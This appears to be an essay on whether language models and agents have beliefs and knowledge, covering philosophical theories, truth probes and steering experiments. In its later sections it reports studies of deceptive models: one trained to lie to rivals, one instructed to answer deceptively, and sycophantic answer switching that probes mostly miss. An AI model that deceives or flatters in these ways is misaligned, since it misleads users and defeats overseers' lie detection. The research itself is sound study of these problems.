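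None of this settles whether a persona can have beliefs of its own. Suppose a user tells a model to play a medieval sailor who fears falling off the edge of the world. The sailor's answers may fit together well, and one hidden number might predict them. Smolin and Wilder's method could measure how far that number differs from the model's number without the instruction. It could also check whether the sailor gives the same answers in other conversations, or when another model plays him. If he did, an observer could predict his answers without knowing which model was playing him. An interpretationist would then have some reason to ascribe the beliefs to the sailor, although novelists also create predictable characters without anyone thinking that those characters have beliefs.

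## Is the right behaviour enough for belief and knowledge?

A language model's answers can fit together as a believer's would, but whether this makes it a believer depends on what, if anything, belief requires besides the right behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compared the main philosophical theories of belief and concluded that nearly all of them allow some existing AI systems to have beliefs.

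### Beliefs in a text file

Their argument is about language agents, programs that combine a language model with plain-English files recording what the agent has observed, what it wants and what it plans to do. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues put a group of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent started with a short description of its job, relationships and goals. As an agent moved around the town, the program added sentences about what the agent saw to its "memory stream". The language model, GPT-3.5, scored these memories for importance, selected those relevant to the agent's situation and used them to write a plan for the day. One agent's description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. That agent met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like.

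| Theory | What a believer needs | Does the agent have beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| **Dispositionalism without feelings** | The right dispositions to act and think | Yes |
| **Interpretationism** | Behaviour that makes good sense in the light of its beliefs and desires | Yes |
| **Representationalism** | Inner representations that play the right role | Yes |
| **Psychofunctionalism** | States with the role that scientific psychology finds for belief in humans | Perhaps not |
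| **Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism** | The right dispositions to act, think and feel | Only partly, if it feels nothing |

An interpretationist can cite the party, because without the goal of holding it, little connects the agent's many conversations or explains why the party took shape. A representationalist can cite the sentences stored in the agent's memory stream. Jerry Fodor's version of representationalism requires states that can be true or false, have causal powers, and mostly obey the generalisations of everyday psychology, such as that people do what they think will get them what they want. The stored sentences are true or false, and they affect what the agent does.

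But an agent can have a sentence in its files without being disposed to act on it, and can be disposed to act on something its files don't contain. Suppose the memory stream contains "The café closes at five", but the model never retrieves this sentence, and the agent books the café for six. That may only be forgetfulness, which people suffer from too. The opposite case matters more. The agent sends its invitations before the party, taking for granted that guests need to hear about a party in advance, though no file says so. If the agent believes this, the belief must be somewhere in the language model. Yet Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that a language model on its own has stable enough desires to count as an agent. Their case for representationalism is therefore strong only for what the files contain.

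It is also unclear what gives the sentences their meaning. Sentences in a diary are true or false too, but only because people read and write English. A defender can reply that these sentences, unlike a diary's, guide the agent that contains them. Whether that is enough depends on what makes any inner state represent something, which Fodor's three conditions leave open. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* draws on several theories of representation to address this question for language models.

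Interpretationism has a different weakness. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, points out that any behaviour makes sense if we ascribe strange enough beliefs and preferences. If the agent had insulted everyone in Smallville, we could say that it wanted an empty party. He concludes that an interpreter has to compare the agent with some standard of what a rational agent ought to believe in its circumstances. An interpretationist also has to decide how far a believer can fall short of this standard.

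### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that behaves in the right way but, he argued, has no intelligence. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. It converses as sensibly as its programmers could, but it only looks up each reply in the list.

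Nobody could build this machine. If a person could make a thousand different remarks at each of thirty turns, the list would need 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But this doesn't answer Block, because if having a mind depended only on what a thing would say, anything that would say the right things would have a mind, however it worked.

Dispositionalists can answer that belief also involves dispositions to think. Block's machine never draws a conclusion, and when someone tells it something, nothing in it changes except its place in the list. This is a good answer, but it requires them to distinguish drawing a conclusion from printing one, which they can't do by studying what the machine prints.

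Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose a condition that would also exclude Block's machine, although they introduce it for other reasons. They observe that however complex a marionette's behaviour was, we still wouldn't think it had beliefs, because explaining what it does requires mentioning the puppeteer's thoughts about what it should do. They suggest that a thing has beliefs only if we can explain its behaviour without mentioning anyone else's mental states about that behaviour. A character in a novel fails this test, and so, they think, does a company like Microsoft, which can sue Google only if some lawyer decides to file the papers on its behalf. Block's machine fails too, because its programmers chose each line with the conversation in mind.

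The condition may exclude too much. A soldier on parade turns left because a sergeant decided that he should, but the soldier still has beliefs. The condition also raises a problem for Smallville, where the language model uses an agent's description and memories to work out what such a person would do next, much as a novelist does for a character. If the model has thoughts about the agent, then the agent looks like its marionette. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can avoid this by treating the model as part of the agent. They compare it to the agent's cerebral cortex, which is part of a person and not someone else controlling her. But then whether the agent has beliefs depends even more on what happens inside the model.

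### Prediction and feeling

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan urges caution about saying that language models believe things. Developers train these models to predict the next piece of a text, and he thinks we should remember this when a chatbot's fluency tempts us to describe it as we would a person. We ordinarily apply "believes" to creatures that interact with the world and can find out that they were wrong. A bare language model can't look outside to check whether it is raining. On this view, predicting that "Madrid" will probably follow "The capital of Spain is" isn't the same as believing that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Shanahan thinks "believes" becomes more appropriate when a language model is part of a larger system that interacts with the world, so his caution may not apply to every language agent.

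In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann reject arguments that language models can't have beliefs. Training a model to predict text doesn't rule out beliefs, because keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text. Similarly, natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, and some evolved beliefs because knowing where the water was helped them survive. This shows only that a model trained to predict text could have beliefs. To find out whether one does, we need to know how it makes its predictions.

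Another objection is that machines feel nothing. If beliefs require dispositions to feel, as Schwitzgebel holds, a system without feelings is at best a borderline believer. Feelings might also matter indirectly, through desire. According to the hedonic theory, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. Stalnaker defined belief and desire together, so if desires needed feelings, beliefs as he defined them would too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could want to do her duty without taking pleasure in it. They also think it is an open question whether language agents are conscious. On one well-known theory, a mental state is conscious if many parts of the mind can use it, and they suggest that the memory stream may already meet this condition.

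### How to read a claim's truth from inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that researchers should look inside language models for beliefs. Economists can measure a person's credences by paying her for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it. Researchers can, however, see every number inside a model, change any of them and start again from the same state, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein's pessimism about behavioural evidence now seems overstated for the strongest models, since Smolin and Wilder predicted those models' bets quite well. But researchers still have good reason to look inside, because they can't easily tell from behaviour whether a model is honest or just says what its evaluator thinks.

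Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal representation of truth. This would be some way in which the model marks a claim as true or false, or as more or less likely, and uses the mark to work out what to say. The usual tool for finding one is a *probe*, a small separate program that researchers train as follows:

1. They collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru".
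2. They give each statement to the model and record an *activation*, a list of thousands of numbers that one layer of the model computes at a certain point in the text, often the last word or full stop.
3. They look for weights *w* and a constant *b* that make *w* · *h* + *b* positive when the statement is true and negative when it is false, where *h* is the activation.
4. They test the probe on new statements.

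If an activation had only two numbers, the statement about France might produce (3, 1) and the one about Peru (1, 4). With weights of (2, −1) and a constant of −1, the probe gives France a score of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 − 1 = 4 and Peru a score of 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 − 1 = −3, so it classifies both correctly. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction if moving along it leads from false statements to true ones.

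Probes can be very accurate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one by Bürger and colleagues that correctly classified 94 per cent of a set of clearly true and clearly false statements, using a middle layer of Llama 3 8B.

Other probes recover something like credences. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports experiments in which models read long sequences of symbols from 40 artificial processes. Each process moves between hidden states, and an ideal observer who reads the symbols can calculate how likely each state is at each point. A probe fitted to a fifth of the positions in a sequence accurately recovered those probabilities at the other positions. The probabilities are "belief states" in a technical sense, because they are the ones an observer of the process ought to have.

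### Four conditions

An accurate probe may be detecting something other than belief. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four conditions for counting a representation as a belief, which it can meet to varying degrees.

| Condition | What it requires | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | The representation is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs | It marks "Paris is in Peru" as true |
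| **Coherence** | It is consistent, covers logical combinations of claims and doesn't change when the wording does | It marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true |
| **Uniformity** | The same method of reading it works for different subjects | The method works for cities but not for numbers |
| **Use** | The model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to say | Changing it makes no difference to what the model says |

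They require accuracy because they think true beliefs should help explain why language models perform so well. But in any set of well-known facts, other properties coincide with truth, such as being true and easy to check online, or being true and widely believed in the West, and a probe could have learned any of these instead. Levinstein and Herrmann found an example when they tested a probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on statements without negations. When the test included sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", the probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

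Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent believer won't be confident both that it does and that it doesn't. Coherence isn't enough either, because sorting sentences by whether most Westerners believe them can also be fairly coherent.

Uniformity is the condition least obviously required for belief. A model could keep track of truth even if it did so in one way for geography and in another for arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that they include uniformity partly for practical reasons, because a method that works only where researchers already know the answers would be little help in discovering what a model believes about anything else.

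Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, raise a difficulty about the labels on the training statements. Researchers label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false because they can look at a map, but a model that has never come across Bissau may have no view. A probe that has to answer "true" or "false" will ascribe one to it anyway. They therefore distinguish three cases using thresholds:

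- A claim is true for the model if the model's information gives it a probability of at least ζ.
- It is false for the model if its negation has a probability of at least ξ.
- Otherwise it is neither.

If both thresholds are 0.8 and the model gives the claim about Bissau a probability of 0.4, the claim is neither true nor false for it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither" and tested them on 16 models, using invented places such as "Staakess" for "neither". They found that models represent "neither" differently from both "true" and "false", and that truth and falsehood aren't simply opposites on one scale. They also warn against reading a probe's score as a credence, because a score of 0.5 might mean that the model is uncertain or only that the probe is bad.

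### Does the model use what the probe reads?

The condition of use matters most for the dispute about behaviour because it connects a model's internal states to what the model does. Researchers test it by changing the model's activations and checking whether its answers change.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions. Large models did well on accuracy and moderately on coherence. Their behaviour changed reliably when the researchers pushed activations along the direction a probe had found. Probes trained on varied subjects found truth directions that worked across those subjects. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, on some standard philosophical accounts, language models can have beliefs.

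But changing what a model does isn't the same as changing it in the way a new belief would. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a general truth direction that worked for every kind of statement they tried, and other directions that each worked for only one kind. They then pushed Llama 8B's activations along these directions while it considered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the probability of a right answer to that of a wrong one. Pushing along the specific directions raised this ratio by about 5 per cent on average, while pushing along the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. These effects are small, and Ying and colleagues say that the pushes changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers. Still, the general direction did worse on use, although it best meets the condition of uniformity.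 Ying and colleagues suggest that it may just be a mixture of specific directions, and that only the specific ones affect what the model says.

They also tested whether probes can detect when a model is saying what a user wants to hear. They asked a model a science question, then asked it again after the user had claimed expertise and endorsed another answer. Sometimes the model switched to the user's answer, and probes trained on ordinary truths and falsehoods were barely better than chance at detecting these switches. Such a probe wouldn't distinguish someone like Olga, who praised a leader she feared, from a sincere supporter. A probe trained on all the kinds of lying together did much better, so the information was present in the model, but researchers had to know which kinds of lie to include in the training.

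In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a probe's truth direction affect a model's answers. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into 16,384 simpler features. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and again by how strongly the model's answer depended on them. Only about 12 per cent of the top features were on both lists. Removing these shared features changed between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that were only on the first list changed 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent. When they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between the first two groups was smaller, with shared features changing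 12 per cent of the answers and probe-only features changing 8.5 per cent.

The changes didn't make the model honest. In one test, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went the other way. The shared features do influence the answer, but removing them seems mainly to make the model less likely to say "True". If someone stopped believing that Paris was in France, we would also expect her to stop recommending it to a friend who wanted to visit France.

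*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a more extreme case, a model that had learned through rewards never to answer truthfully when dealing with a rival. A probe could read the truth from its activations perfectly. But pushing the activations along the probe's direction, by up to 8.6 per cent of their typical size, produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any strength. A liar also relies on her beliefs, since she has to know the truth to avoid it. If the experimenters had reversed the belief behind a lie, the model should sometimes have told the truth by accident. Perhaps the model didn't rely on the signal the probe read, or the pushes were too weak to reverse anything.

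These experiments give some support to the view that language models have internal states that work like beliefs, but much less to the idea that each model uses a single internal marker of truth for every subject.

### What to look for behind the behaviour

Levi and Morgenbesser's account of "believes" as a place-holder suggests how to combine the two kinds of evidence, though this is an inference from their 1964 article and they did not say it about machines. If a model's answers fit together as a believer's would, we can say it believes things, because the word marks a difference we can't yet explain between this model and others. But using the word commits us to looking for the conditions that explain the difference, and we may have to change our minds when we find them.

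Suppose we talk to Block's machine without knowing how it works. It tells us that it is going to rain, advises us to take an umbrella and suggests moving the picnic indoors. We reasonably assume that one condition in the machine accounts for all three remarks. Then we open it and find that each remark comes from a separate entry in a list. Nothing in the machine does what we assumed its belief about rain did, so we have good reason to stop saying that it has that belief. If psychologists found that one condition accounts for everything we explain by Maya's belief about rain, they would have no reason to stop saying that she has it.

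Language models may fall somewhere in between. If one state guides a model's answers about cities and another guides its answers about numbers, we can still say that it has beliefs about both, because "believes that Paris is in France" and "believes that seven is prime" don't have to refer to the same condition. It would be a bigger problem if the model used one state to answer a question about Paris and an unrelated one to plan a trip there.

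Behaviour still matters when researchers look inside a model. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the search for beliefs in a model as listing the features of belief and checking whether some inner state has them. Researchers get much of that list from what believers do. Without the list, they could find thousands of patterns in a model's activations and have no reason to call any of them a belief.

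### Right by luck

Even if a model has beliefs, it may not know anything. Kazakhstan changed the name of its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back in 2022. We could ask three models today to pick the capital's current name from a list. One is a guesser that always picks the first option, one is an old model trained only on texts written before 2019, and one is a recent model trained on texts up to this year.

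| Question | Guesser | Old model | Recent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the capital Astana or Almaty?** | Astana | Astana | Astana |
| **Is the capital Almaty or Astana?** | Almaty | Astana | Astana |
| **In 2021, was it Almaty, Astana or Nur-Sultan?** | Almaty | Astana | Nur-Sultan |

All three answer the top question correctly. Rewording it shows that the guesser was lucky and probably had no belief about Kazakhstan. The old model still answers correctly when the wording changes, so it has a better claim to a belief, and its belief is true. But it is lucky too, because it would have given the same answer in 2021, when that answer was wrong, and it became right again without learning anything. Rewording a question helps to distinguish a belief from a guess, but it can't show that the belief is knowledge.

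Levi thought that a full belief is knowledge if it is true. On that view, the old model can know that the capital is Astana. Many philosophers also require justification. The old model has that too, in a way, since every atlas it learned from supported its answer. In 1963, Edmund Gettier used cases with this structure to argue that a justified true belief can fail to be knowledge.

Another proposal is that knowledge is true belief from a reliable source. This leaves it unclear whether the old model knows the capital's name. Capitals rarely change their names, so old atlases are very reliable for them in general, but they have been unreliable for Kazakhstan. The old model fails two stricter conditions for knowledge. A belief is *safe* if it couldn't easily have been false, and *sensitive* if the believer wouldn't have held it had it been false. If Kazakhstan had kept the name Nur-Sultan, the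 old model would still output "Astana", whereas the recent model would have been trained on text about Nur-Sultan and would output that name.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that artificial systems can meet all of these conditions. A machine can form its beliefs by methods as reliable as we like, and those beliefs can be both safe and sensitive. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best objection is that justification comes from how things *seem* to a believer, and that nothing seems any way to a machine. They reply that machines might have conscious experience, and that this theory of justification has serious problems.

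Friedl and colleagues define exactly what it means to be in a position to know something. An agent is in a position to know the value of a variable if, whatever it may observe, the true model of the world gives one value a probability of 1. The football referee whose linesmen sometimes make mistakes is therefore never in a position to know whether a player is offside. The referee with perfect linesmen is in a position to know, but if he thinks someone has bribed them, he still doesn't know. The definition is so demanding that even the recent model isn't in a position to know the name of the capital, because there is some chance that Kazakhstan changed it last week. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use "knowledge" much more loosely, for whatever information a model has retained from training. That information could strongly support a false claim, so their thresholds are closer to a definition of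 confident belief.

The choice of definition may matter for explaining action, even though true belief is enough for success. Herrmann and Levinstein make true beliefs central to explaining what models do well, and the old model can address a parcel to the capital of Kazakhstan as successfully as the recent one. But the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 2000 that knowledge often explains action better. In his example, a burglar searches a house all night because he knows there is a diamond in it. If he had merely believed this, perhaps because someone had falsely told him the diamond was under the bed, he might have given up after looking there.

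The two models could differ in the same way. Suppose each is looking for an embassy in Astana and finds a page from 2021 that calls the capital Nur-Sultan. The recent model recognises the old name and carries on. The old model may decide that it was wrong about the capital and start looking for a different city. A defender of true belief can reply that the recent model succeeds because it has another true belief, about the change of name. That explains this case well, but it would be hard to list in advance every true belief that might help. If we say that the recent model knows the capital, we can expect it to cope with many such surprises without such a list.

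No probe could establish on its own that a model has knowledge, however we define knowledge. The old model's weights are the same now as in 2021, so a probe would find the same belief about Astana at both times. But that belief was false in 2021 and is true today.
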